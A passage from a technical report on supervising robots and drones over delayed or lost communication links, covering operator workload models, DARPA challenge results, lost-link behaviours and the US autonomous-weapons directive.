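and the break-even delay for software that fails 3 times in 10 falls from 2.1 seconds to 1.0. That is slightly shorter than for software that fails 1 time in 10 but only at the end. For a designer with a working link, teaching a robot to recognise early that it is out of its depth can be worth as much as removing two-thirds of its failures.

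Robots cannot detect some of their own failures. The 2010 review describes an experiment by Chadwick with "contextual errors", in which a robot works correctly but does the wrong thing for the situation, such as driving smoothly down a poor route. Only the operator can notice such an error, and the operator's view is delayed and often poor. Chadwick's operators had particular difficulty noticing these errors because their attention was limited.

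### Outages remove the rescue

In an outage the operator cannot take over, so the second term of the model disappears. If the task cannot wait, software that fails 3 times in 10 leaves the valve open 3 times in 10.

The difference grows when a vehicle has several jobs in a row. With a working link and a delay of 2 seconds, software that fails 1 time in 10 gets through ten jobs in about 340 seconds on average, against 420 for the operator, because the operator repairs each failure as it happens. In an outage, the chance that all ten succeed is

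$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

so a robot that is clearly the better choice on a slow link will usually get stuck on a dead one. To finish ten jobs nine times out of ten, it may fail only about 1 time in 100 on each.

If the task can wait, the choice is between letting the software try and doing nothing until the link returns. Suppose the outage will last 2 minutes and the delay afterwards will be 2 seconds. Waiting takes 120 + 42 = 162 seconds. If the software starts at once and a failed attempt does no harm, the average is

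$$0.7 \times 30 + 0.3 \times 162 \approx 70\ \text{s}$$

even with software that fails 3 times in 10. Trying is worthwhile here however unreliable the software is, since the worst outcome is the same as waiting.

Autonomy is harder to justify when a failure can tip the robot over. If a crew needs an hour to recover it, letting the software try is faster on average than waiting only if less than about 3.5 per cent of attempts fail. For a 10-minute outage the limit rises to about 15 per cent, because the wait is longer. A designer therefore needs two failure rates, one for failures that leave the vehicle safe and one for failures that disable it. The success rate alone doesn't distinguish between them.

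### Degraded links at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

In the 2015 finals of DARPA's Robotics Challenge, 23 teams sent mostly human-shaped robots through a mock disaster site. The robots earned one point for each of eight tasks: driving a vehicle, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall, doing a surprise task, crossing rubble or debris, and climbing stairs. A fall carried a 10-minute penalty.

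The operators could not see the site directly, and DARPA deliberately degraded their links. One link was always open but carried at most 9,600 bits per second. Pictures and laser scans came over a much faster link, but while the robot was indoors, that link opened for only about a second at a time, with gaps of up to 30 seconds.

The slow line could carry the robot's posture but hardly any pictures. For a robot with 30 joints, an update that gives the angle and speed of each joint in 16 bits takes 960 bits, so the line could carry ten updates a second. A picture of 640 by 480 pixels, compressed to 0.1 bit per pixel, would take over 3 seconds to send.

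Boston Engineering, which DARPA selected to lead a study of how people and robots worked together at the event, describes how teams worked between laser scans. Teams kept the last good scan on the screen as a three-dimensional scene and moved a drawing of the robot through it, using the joint angles from the slow line. Many also showed a "ghost", a second drawing of the robot as it stood when the last scan arrived. At IHMC, one of the most successful teams, the operator placed a virtual valve over the real one in the scan. The software then worked out the arm's movements relative to the virtual valve, so the robot could turn the real one with hardly any new pictures.

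Every team's robot needed input from its operator. The operator usually identified the object and marked its position, and the robot calculated and carried out the movement. On flat ground an operator might mark a destination and leave the footsteps to the software, but on rubble or stairs some operators set each footstep themselves. But a falling robot hits the ground long before an operator can respond, so MIT's robot could take a quick step by itself when it sensed it was about to fall.

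These methods failed when the scene on the screen no longer matched the real one. Some robots made the right movements to grasp the valve while the valve was beside the hand, because the software had lost track of the robot's position in an old scan. In a complete blackout, the drawing would be even less reliable, because it would show only the commands the operator had sent, whether or not the robot had carried them out. Boston Engineering concludes that complete blackouts in real operations would require much more autonomy, and that the ghost method would work less well where other things are moving.

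The study's main finding was that a team's success did not depend on how much autonomy it used, although DARPA had designed the event to favour autonomy. Some successful teams changed how their operators worked to suit the data limits, while others ignored the limits. Of the interface techniques the researchers compared, only simulating a movement before carrying it out made a statistically significant difference. Highly trained teams that did this were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not.

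This is weak evidence against autonomy. Teams differed in their robots and training as well as their software, and the comparison covered only part of the range of autonomy because no robot was fully autonomous. The slow link also stayed open throughout, and an operator who always knows the robot's posture and gets a new image at least every half minute can do a great deal in a building where nothing moves. The teams also knew the tasks in advance and had prepared virtual objects for them.

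The shape of the robot seems to have mattered more than its software. Robots that could rest stably on wheels, tracks or several legs fell in 2.4 per cent of their attempts to move around, compared with 10.3 per cent for the others, and took four of the top five places. In the model, a stable body lowers the chance of failure and shortens the break-even delay, even if the software stays the same. It also helps in an outage, because a robot that is hard to tip over is more likely to fail safely.

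### Slower recovery when automation fails

The model assumes that after a failure, the operator does the job as quickly as if there had been no automation. Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested a version of this assumption in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task*. Thirty people did a simulated control task at different levels of automation, which sometimes failed. While the automation worked, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

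In an experiment that the 2010 Army review summarises, Manzey and colleagues found a similar drawback. An automated aid helped people find faults in a simulated system and left them more capacity for a second task. But about half of them followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong, and those who had used the highest level of automation did worse when they had to return to manual control. Manzey and colleagues recommend medium levels of automation where people need to keep their manual skills.

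In a 2006 Army review, Chen and colleagues give two reasons for such results. People stop watching a system that usually works, so they miss its failures, and they lose skills they no longer practise. The review also cites Dixon and Wickens, who found that automation that is only about 60 to 70 per cent reliable may bring no benefit.

Slow recovery from failures raises the break-even delay. Suppose an operator who has been watching the software takes an extra 20 seconds after a failure to work out what happened and undo it. The break-even delay rises from 2.1 to 2.9 seconds for software that fails 3 times in 10, but only from 1.1 to 1.4 seconds for software that fails 1 time in 10. Slow recovery therefore matters more with less reliable software, although operators get the least practice at recovering when the software is very reliable.

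The experiments do not show whether the effect is as large over a slow link. Their participants could see the system's state without delay, but a remote operator has to work out what is happening from delayed video, which should make recovery harder. Lost manual skill may matter less over a slow link, because at a delay of 4 seconds the operator spends 40 of the 62 seconds waiting, and practice cannot shorten the wait.

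A medium level of automation, such as software that acts only with the operator's approval, keeps the operator involved while the link works, but the vehicle stops when the link fails. Operators who expect outages need more automated vehicles, but this leaves them less prepared if something has gone wrong when the link returns. Regular practice at taking over, with the delay included, seems better than keeping the vehicle dependent on approval.

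### What autonomy in 2025 and 2026 changes

A person using move-and-wait still loses one delay per correction, as in 1963, but autonomous software has improved quickly. Break-even delays based on the robots of 2006 or 2015 are therefore probably too long for many tasks today.

In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human pilots, including three former world champions, at a competition in Abu Dhabi. It flew at up to about 96 kilometres per hour using one forward camera and an on-board computer. The break-even delay for this task has fallen to about zero, since the software beat pilots whose video links were designed to minimise delay. However, the course was fixed and a crash meant only losing a race. The result shows how fast on-board control has become, but it is much weaker evidence of how well such control would cope with an unfamiliar street.

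In the war in Ukraine, jamming often breaks a small drone's link as it nears its target. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar (2025) estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, an operator needs about seven drones per target without the software and between one and two with it. These are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

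The Ukrainian figures also show that operators often fail over a jammed link, whereas the valve model assumes they always succeed in the end. When manual control fails 8 times in 10, software that fails 3 times in 10 is a large improvement, even though it would do worse than an operator with a good link and a short delay.

Autonomous steering avoids the link delay only if the software runs on the vehicle. The lane-keeping software in the 2026 simulation became unreliable at delays well under a second because it steered from delayed video. Software at the operator's end of the link can therefore fail at delays that a careful human driver would handle by slowing down.

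Software may also fail more often during an outage than it did in tests, because whatever cut the link can also cause the software to fail. An enemy who jams the command link may also jam satellite navigation, and a vehicle that relied on it must then find its way with cameras, perhaps through smoke or in the dark. If software fails on 1 job in 10 on a test range and 3 in 10 under jamming, its chance of finishing ten jobs in a row falls from about 35 per cent to about 3 per cent.

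## Supervising several vehicles through communication outages

An operator with ten vehicles can help only one at a time, so each vehicle is unattended most of the time even on a perfect link. An outage lengthens that time for all of them, and the operator does not choose when it starts. When the link returns, several vehicles may need help at once, and the operator has to find out what happened to each before deciding which to help first.

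### Neglect by choice and neglect by outage

Neglect tolerance is how long a vehicle keeps performing acceptably without human attention. The idea comes from Crandall and Goodrich's *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, which plots a robot's effectiveness against the time since its operator last attended to it. The curve for a teleoperated robot starts high and drops almost vertically, while the curve for a fully autonomous robot is a flat line at a lower level. A robot that follows waypoints lies in between, with a curve that stays high for a while before it falls. Crandall and Goodrich wanted designers to push the bend in that curve as far to the right as possible. They also offered a rule of thumb that a more autonomous robot can handle fewer kinds of task.

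Neglect tolerance depends on the surroundings as well as the vehicle. In simulated searches by Olsen and Wood, which the 2010 Army review by Chen and colleagues summarises, one person could handle up to nine of the most autonomous robots in fairly open surroundings but only five in cluttered ones.

Crandall and Goodrich noticed that an operator who turns from robot A to robot B introduces a delay in controlling robot A, "albeit a voluntary one". They therefore suggested using methods designed for long delays to control a team of neglected robots.

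The comparison works less well in the other direction, because vehicles tolerate voluntary neglect much more easily than outages. An operator who decides to leave a vehicle can first give it enough waypoints or park it somewhere safe, and can come back early if an alarm sounds. An outage may begin halfway through a correction, and the operator receives no alarms and doesn't know how long it will last. If a vehicle can work for 20 minutes after each visit and the link fails at a random moment, the vehicle has on average only 10 of those minutes left.

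### Waiting for help on a working link

The simplest estimate of how many vehicles one person can supervise, called the fan-out, compares neglect time $NT$ with interaction time $IT$, the time it takes to put a vehicle right:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

A vehicle that works alone for 19 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help gives a fan-out of 20. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, showed that this is too optimistic because it leaves out the time vehicles spend waiting. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator helps another one. It may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong, which can take from seconds to minutes. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time, $WT$, to the formula:

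$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If each vehicle waits just one minute for its minute of help, the fan-out falls from 20 to 10.5.

The data came from a simulation in which one person supervised four highly autonomous drones attacking air defences. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, and lost situation awareness accounted for the largest part of the waiting. Capacity still fell by 36 per cent when the drones were set to act unless the operator vetoed them, which is about level 6 on the ten-level automation scale. That much automation should have removed most of the queues, but operators still had to notice problems.

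Trouvain and Wolf found the same kind of waiting in an experiment described in the 2010 Army review. People used two, four or eight simulated ground robots to inspect a set of sites. They completed more inspections with four robots than with two, but no more with eight than with four. Going from two robots to four more than doubled the average time a robot spent waiting at a site for its operator.

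### The backlog after an outage

Suppose ten vehicles each need help every 20 minutes, and each request takes the operator one minute. If the requests are evenly spread, one arrives every two minutes and the operator is busy half the time. If the link to all ten then fails for six minutes, three requests build up. They need only three minutes of work, but clearing them takes six minutes because new requests keep arriving.

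| Vehicle needs help at minute | Operator starts helping at minute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 7 | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 8 | 3 minutes |
| 7 | 9 | 2 minutes |
| 9 | 10 | 1 minute |
| 11 | 11 | none |

The operator is busy until minute 12. Two of the vehicles that had to wait sent their requests for help at minutes 7 and 9, after the link had come back.

In general, let $N$ be the number of vehicles, $h$ the time each request takes and $P$ the time between one vehicle's requests. The operator's workload, the share of time that requests would fill on a perfect link, is

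$$\rho = \frac{Nh}{P} = \frac{10 \times 1}{20} = 0.5$$

An outage of length $D$ leaves work that takes $\rho D$ to do. While the operator clears it, which takes a time $c$, another $\rho c$ of work arrives. The operator has caught up when the time spent equals all the work that has come in:

$$c = \rho D + \rho c \quad\text{so}\quad c = \frac{\rho D}{1-\rho}$$

After a six-minute outage, an operator supervising four vehicles needs only 1.5 minutes to catch up. With 16 vehicles, catching up takes 24 minutes, so a short outage occupies a busy operator long after it ends.

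If outages repeat, the operator has to catch up before the next one. Let each period of contact last $U$. Catching up requires $c$ to be less than $U$, which rearranges to

$$\rho < \frac{U}{U+D}$$

The operator's workload must be smaller than the fraction of time the vehicles are in contact. If ten vehicles are in contact for 4 minutes in every 10, five requests arrive in each cycle and the operator can answer four, so the number of vehicles left waiting grows by one each cycle.

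Barely meeting the condition is not enough, because the operator then works without a break whenever the link is up. Cummings and Mitchell report that several studies found people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The last column below applies that 70 per cent limit to the time in contact.

| Share of time in contact | Most vehicles if the operator never rests | Most vehicles if the operator is busy 70% of the time in contact |
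|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 | 14 |
| 75% | 14 | 10 |
| 50% | 9 | 7 |
| 25% | 4 | 3 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |

The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions, which don't all err in the same direction. It spreads requests evenly, but real requests arrive in clusters, such as when several vehicles reach the same flooded road, and clusters make queues longer. It assumes that waiting makes a request no harder to deal with, but a vehicle that has drifted off course for six minutes may take longer to correct than one that has drifted for one. It also treats all requests as equally important, although helping the most urgent vehicle first would change which vehicles wait without reducing the total work.

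The formula exaggerates the backlog in long outages. A vehicle that has stopped to wait for help does not make a second request, so ten vehicles can never have a backlog of more than ten requests. After a 20-minute outage the formula gives 20 minutes to catch up, but ten stopped vehicles need only 10 minutes. An hour's outage leaves the same ten requests, although most of the vehicles have stood idle for most of the hour. For long outages, idle time is a better measure of the harm than the length of the queue.

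### All vehicles at once, or one at a time

An outage that affects every vehicle at once wastes the operator's time as well as the vehicles'. If outages affect vehicles independently, the operator can help those still in contact.

Suppose each of ten vehicles is out of contact half the time, but at unrelated moments. On average five are reachable, and the chance that all ten are out at once is

$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$$

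The operator almost always has a vehicle to help, so one person can supervise close to 19 vehicles, the limit with a perfect link, instead of 9. Each vehicle benefits much less, because with six-minute outages, half of all requests still begin during an outage and wait an average of three minutes for it to end, whether or not the operator is free.

The advantage shrinks when contact is rare. If each vehicle is reachable only 10 per cent of the time, all ten are out of reach about 35 per cent of the time. The operator can then work at most 65 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if the outages coincide.

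Hills and buildings tend to cut off vehicles separately. A jammer beside the operator's antenna, or the loss of the satellite that carries all the links, cuts off every vehicle at once. A jammer in the field cuts off only the vehicles near it, which are probably working on the same task and need help with the same problem. A planner who treats these vehicles' outages as independent will therefore assign too many vehicles to one operator.

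### Rebuilding the picture

When the link returns, the operator first has to work out which vehicles are in trouble and what has changed around them, which the calculation so far has left out. If this takes two minutes of every six-minute contact, and outages also last six minutes, the operator can answer requests for only 4 minutes in every 12, and the most vehicles one person can keep up with falls from nine to six. If contact and outage instead alternate every minute, an operator who needs a minute to get oriented never answers a request. Getting oriented probably takes less time after a shorter outage, but half an hour of contact in one stretch should still be more useful than the same half hour split into thirty pieces.

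During an outage, the operator's map can be misleading. If a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second last reported six minutes ago, it may be anywhere within 3.6 kilometres of its icon. With ten vehicles and separate outages, the icons show positions from different times, so two vehicles that look close enough to help each other may be several kilometres apart. A display can mark each icon with its age and draw a circle around it that grows until the next report, so the operator can see which positions are least certain.

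People often miss what has changed when new data arrive. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser had people watch video from an aerial and a ground vehicle, find targets, plan routes and answer messages. They also had to notice when the icon of a target they had already found moved on the map. The 2010 Army review reports that participants noticed very few of these changes, especially when the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed at the same moment. People could miss even more when an outage ends, because many icons may move at once.

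In another experiment described in the review, St. John and colleagues had people monitor a naval display of about 50 aircraft that went blank for 30 or 120 seconds, much like what an operator sees in an outage. A list of what had changed during the blank, linked to the map, helped them resume their task. A video replay of the missing period was worse than no help.

In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues thought the replay might have failed because people had to watch all of it. They built a replay with a timeline of bookmarked events, so that an operator could jump to the moment a threat appeared. Nine students each supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes. The experimenters called each student to another room six times, for about two minutes, to find streets on an online map. Some students had bookmarks, some also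 had a replay at ten times normal speed, and the rest had only the ordinary message log.

Students with either kind of replay noticed 90 per cent of the events they had missed, compared with 75 per cent for students without replay, but they did not recover significantly faster. Scott and colleagues report that the aids led to significantly more accurate simple decisions, but the p-value was 0.102, just above their lenient significance threshold of 0.1. For complex decisions the aids made no significant difference (p = 0.82).

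In one of those complex decisions, a danger area appeared across a drone's route during the interruption and began moving south, so the better detour was to the north. A student who saw only the latest map knew where the danger was but not which way it was moving. An operator whose link came back with only current positions would have the same problem.

The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* describes a later experiment that gave similar help to a mission commander working with a team of drone operators. People recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately with it.

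In both replay experiments, the computer kept recording while the person was away, so the missing history was ready to view. After a real outage, that history is on the vehicles and has to cross the link before anyone can replay it, competing with requests for help. A short list of changes is quicker to send as well as quicker to read.

None of these experiments cut the link between an operator and several moving vehicles. The interruption studies took away the operator or the display, and the capacity studies by Cummings and Mitchell and by Trouvain and Wolf measured queues rather than outages. A direct test would vary the length of the outages, the number of vehicles and whether they lost contact together, then measure how long operators took to catch up and how many changes they missed. Without such a test, the two minutes allowed for getting oriented in the example above is a guess, and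 so are the vehicle limits that depend on it.

### Robots underground: the 2021 Subterranean Challenge

The closest large-scale trial of intermittent supervision was DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, in which teams sent robots into unknown courses in caves and tunnels to identify objects and report their locations to within 5 metres. The final took place in September 2021 in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, and the deciding run lasted 60 minutes. A human supervisor at a base station directed each team's robots, but rock blocked the radio signals, so robots often worked out of contact. Objects counted only once the base station had reported them, so a discovery made out of range earned no points until the information reached the station.

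Teams extended the network as the robots advanced. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes a mesh network in which the base station and the walking and wheeled robots relayed each other's signals. Some of the walking robots also dropped small relay radios, called breadcrumbs, on the supervisor's command. The flying robots used the network but did not relay signals for others.

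Robots also carried data physically. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes how the robots of Team CSIRO Data61, from Australia's national research agency, exchanged data when they met, so that one could deliver another's results to the base along with its own. An exploring robot can therefore stay deep in a tunnel while another makes the trip, but the supervisor's information about the first robot is then delayed by the length of that trip.

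Contacts could be very short. If a network takes 20 seconds to re-form, a robot that is within range for only 10 seconds cannot connect. *Heterogeneous Ground-Air Autonomous Vehicle Networking in Austere Environments* (2022) reports that its mesh software let robots use such brief contacts without stopping to wait for a connection.

The order in which robots sent data mattered a great deal. Before the final, the same team's robots repeatedly sent their complete maps to the supervisor. The engineers estimated that sending them once a second would have needed 5.4 gigabytes, which averages 12 megabits per second over a 60-minute run, and a full map keeps growing as the robot explores. The maps filled the channel and delayed reports of found objects. The team switched to sending only the changes in each map and gave urgent messages priority. However, each robot ranked only its own messages, so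 one robot's map could still compete with another's urgent report.

*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) gives the same order, with reports of objects sent first, then positions and maps. Suppose a robot comes into range for 10 seconds on a link that carries 1 megabit per second. A 100-kilobyte report with a picture takes 0.8 seconds to send. A 10-megabyte map takes 80 seconds, so if the map goes first, the robot leaves range before it can send the report. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), by a team that also competed, reports that controlling the order became more important as the volume of data grew. That team also added ways to estimate how much data each robot had waiting to send and how much bandwidth it would have at a given place.

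A military vehicle would first send a request for help or a warning, which is usually even smaller. It could then send the history the operator needs to rebuild an understanding of the situation, and finally the full map.

The supervisors mostly set directions and left the movement to the robots. Robinson and colleagues compared a human-supervised team with fully autonomous robots in 16 missions modelled on the challenge. The supervisor helped by redirecting robots to cover more ground and by guiding them over difficult terrain, but some interventions were unnecessary or made things worse.

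The challenge shows that one person can usefully direct a group of robots without continuous contact, but the conditions were favorable. The objects did not move, and a robot that stopped in a tunnel to wait was usually in no danger. Nobody jammed the radios, so a robot that drove back far enough would normally regain contact. Robinson and colleagues compared having a supervisor with having none, so their results do not show how performance changes with longer communication gaps.

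### Who intervenes, and when

The backlog calculation treats every intervention as equally good. A CSIRO experiment tested this assumption with the control screen and robot software from the challenge. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in AI or robotics, and five had substantial experience. In each tunnel the robot eventually got stuck or took a poor route. Participants could intervene once, by placing a waypoint, and a simulation then showed how much more of the tunnel the robot covered.

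Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others. More experienced participants gave the robot time to free itself, and one said afterwards that with more patience they might not have needed to intervene at all. Robots covered more ground after help from the two more experienced groups than they did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel the robot did better without help. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as the experienced group's 6.8 and higher than the middle group's 4.2.

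The ranking of the groups is tentative. Only five participants were experienced, and the analysis treats the 108 trials as independent although each person contributed four. The overall test for differences in area covered gives p = 0.036, which seems inconsistent with the values below 0.001 that Jiang and colleagues report for individual pairs of groups.

The result still matters for a backlog because a poor waypoint creates a second request. If one intervention in five fails and the operator has to repeat it, a request takes 1.25 minutes on average rather than 1. The workload for ten vehicles rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and a six-minute outage takes 10 minutes to clear instead of 6. However, some robots free themselves during an outage, when nobody can interrupt them, which shortens the queue.

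Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help rather than having to notice for themselves that it needed help. Such requests would reduce the waiting that Cummings and Mitchell attributed to lost situation awareness. During an outage, the robot would have to store its request, with the time and the reason, and send it before anything else when contact returned. However, the experiment had only one robot and no outages. Patience is also harder after an outage, because an operator who finds a robot against a wall can't tell whether it has been there for ten seconds or ten minutes unless it has recorded the time.

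### Robots that schedule their own contact

A team can also limit the length of communication gaps by planning when robots will come back into range. *MoRoCo* (Tian, Bao and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for several operators and robots with short-range radios. The operator sets a maximum age, say two minutes, and the system keeps the operator's information about the robots' maps no older than that.

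1. Each robot explores its own area and agrees a time and place to meet another robot.
2. When two robots meet, they merge their maps and note the age of the oldest information they carry about any member of the team.
3. They plan the next meeting. If the oldest information would pass the deadline before it could reach the operator, one of them goes to the operator first.
4. The operator receives the merged map and can send new instructions back with the messenger.

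In a simulated building of 60 by 50 metres, four robots with a two-minute deadline met 23 times and returned to the operator seven times. The oldest information was 118 seconds old when it arrived.

If an operator needs live video or wants to steer a robot by hand, some robots leave the search and form a chain of relays. In a test with four real robots and two operators in an office, the software took about 3 seconds to plan the chain, and the robots took about 27 seconds to get into place. An operator then steered a robot through a door by video. Each operator had only two robots, so the chain took the whole team away from exploring.

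Tian and colleagues compared the system with three existing exploration methods, all with one operator, four robots and a 160-second deadline. The table gives the share of each site that the robots explored, averaged over five runs.

| Site | Best of the three existing methods | MoRoCo without operator instructions | MoRoCo with operator instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 60 × 50 m | 51% | 76% | 100% |
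| Cave, 65 × 57 m | 72% | 81% | 100% |
| Large indoor site, 120 × 90 m | 20% | 33% | 100% |

Tian and colleagues added return trips to the existing methods, which had no built-in deadline, so the first column partly measures how poorly those methods work with a deadline added. The last column reflects more than good instructions, because in MoRoCo the operator can also walk deeper into the site, which shortens every return trip. In another test at a site of the same size, one team of eight robots explored only 33 per cent when the operator could not move far enough to open up new areas. A commander who has to stay behind cover would benefit less from the system.

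Frequent contact can also lead to duplicated exploration. When two teams in the building had to exchange maps at least every 240 seconds, 72 per cent of the area was explored twice, compared with 41 per cent under a 300-second limit. The robots had met before either team had finished its own area.

A deadline lets the operator plan around an outage whose length would otherwise be unknown, which makes it much more like voluntary neglect. If no report is more than two minutes old, the operator knows that a robot moving at 1 metre per second is within 120 metres of its icon. The deadline and this limit on distance both depend on the robots being able to meet. MoRoCo predicts where radios will work from signal measurements that the robots collect. This suits obstacles such as walls, which do not move, but a jammer can switch on after the robots have agreed on a meeting place. In one simulation,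 robots that waited 30 or 60 seconds for a missing partner correctly treated it as broken and replanned without it. Under jamming, the missing partner might be working and only a few metres away, and the others would have no way to tell.

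## What a vehicle does, and may do, when its link is lost

Lost-link behaviour is what engineers program a vehicle to do when it loses contact with its operator, and choosing it is mostly a technical matter. Authority is a separate question about which decisions a person must have made before the link failed. A truck that continues along its route with a load of water and a drone that continues towards a tank have the same lost-link behaviour, but someone must already have decided that the drone may destroy the tank.

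### Return, hold, continue or finish

Many vehicles have no useful lost-link behaviour. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that most of today's unmanned systems fall out of the sky or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link. Designers who want something better mostly choose from four behaviours.

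| Behaviour | Risk to the mission | Risk to bystanders | Risk to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base, or to the last place with contact | Abandons the task, even if the link would have come back in seconds | The vehicle crosses populated ground, perhaps with a weapon aboard | Needs navigation that the jamming may also have broken; an enemy can follow it home |
| Hold position | The task stops, and a vehicle behind a hill may never regain contact | A stopped truck blocks the road; a circling aircraft eventually runs out of fuel | A still vehicle is an easy target |
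| Continue the route | Small while the plan is still good | People may have moved onto the route | May go deeper into the jamming, or into enemy hands |
| Finish the assigned task | Smallest | Largest if the task involves a weapon, because nobody can stop it | The vehicle may be lost, and always is if it is itself the weapon |

The best response depends on why the link failed, which the vehicle usually cannot determine. Suppose a ground robot travelling at 5 metres per second loses contact as it enters a valley 600 metres wide. If the hills are blocking the signal, it can continue and regain contact on the far side in two minutes. If it is driving towards a jammer, continuing across the valley takes it 600 metres closer.

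A robot that backs up a few metres to the last place it had contact may resume its route and lose contact again at the same spot. Unless the operator changes the route, it can repeat this until its battery runs out.

Designers can partly avoid both problems by putting the behaviours in sequence. The robot might continue for two minutes, hold for five and then return. If nine out of ten gaps on that kind of route last less than two minutes, the first stage prevents nine out of ten pointless returns. In the tenth case, the robot drives up to 600 metres in what may be the wrong direction.

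Lost-link behaviour can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost contact on a test flight in Maryland and flew into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault that kept the helicopter from returning as programmed. A year earlier, an American fighter shot down an MQ-9 over Afghanistan because the drone had stopped responding to its crew and was about to leave the country's airspace.

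### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on what a vehicle may do when its link is lost is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers only weapons, so it places no limits on what an unarmed vehicle, such as a supply truck, does when its link fails.

The department calls a weapon system autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous system is intended to attack only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still track those targets, choose when to fire and steer the weapon in its final approach.

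In the first edition, of 2012, the Department of Defense explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to make sure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage any target that an authorised person had not already selected. The Department kept this wording when it later amended that edition.

The 2023 edition omits this sentence, so articles that quote the lost-communications rule as current American policy are quoting a cancelled document. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two editions and found that the definition of an autonomous weapon was almost unchanged, and that the department still listed degraded communications and jamming among the causes of weapon failure.

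Much of the old rule survives through the definitions. If a drone's software is meant to pick a new target after the link fails, the drone is an autonomous weapon, whatever it does while the link works. Three senior officials must then approve it before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it enters service, unless it falls under one of a few exceptions, mostly for defending bases and vehicles against attack. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 edition also let senior officials approve weapons outside its limits, so the practical change may be small. But designers must now work out from a weapon's classification what the 2012 edition stated as a plain rule about jamming.

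The 2023 edition also requires weapons to complete an engagement within a period, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. If the link is down, it cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement. The provision protects people only if someone has set the limits in advance and the weapon can tell when it has passed them.

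Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that American policy does not require a person to approve each strike, although officials and commentators often cite a "human in the loop" requirement. Horowitz was the Pentagon official responsible for updating the directive in 2022. The department requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify what level is appropriate.

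The directive permits more than the Pentagon says its AI does now. When Bloomberg asked about a revision of American targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the military approved the revised doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and the doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them.

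According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. A 13 August copy of the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list under the department's new name, shows the edition of 25 January 2023 with no changes. That is the edition described here. It may since have been replaced, and the current list would show any newer edition.

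People also disagree about what the update should do. Bondar and Mande want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that assigns targets to drones, as well as the drones. Tan (2026) argues for an update rather than a rewrite in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A Senate panel has approved its own provisions on autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law, but it does not specify what human judgment would involve, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports.

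### Selecting a target before or after the link fails

Suppose an operator marks a tank on the video, and the link fails five seconds later. The drone keeps that tank centred in its camera's view and flies into it. A person selected the target, so the drone is semi-autonomous under the directive even though it was out of contact when it struck.

If an operator marks an area around a village, orders a drone to destroy any tank it finds there, and then loses the link, the software chooses the target, even though a person gave the order before the outage. The Department of Defense states that a particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, but a general class of targets, such as a particular model of tank, is not. An order that specifies only a type and a place therefore leaves the weapon to select the target, whether or not the link is working when it strikes.

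Homing munitions that lock on after launch are close to the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The seeker switches on only near the target and homes in on any suitable object it detects. The department still counts these munitions as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the chosen target is the only one in view when the seeker switches on. That likelihood depends heavily on how recently someone observed the target area.

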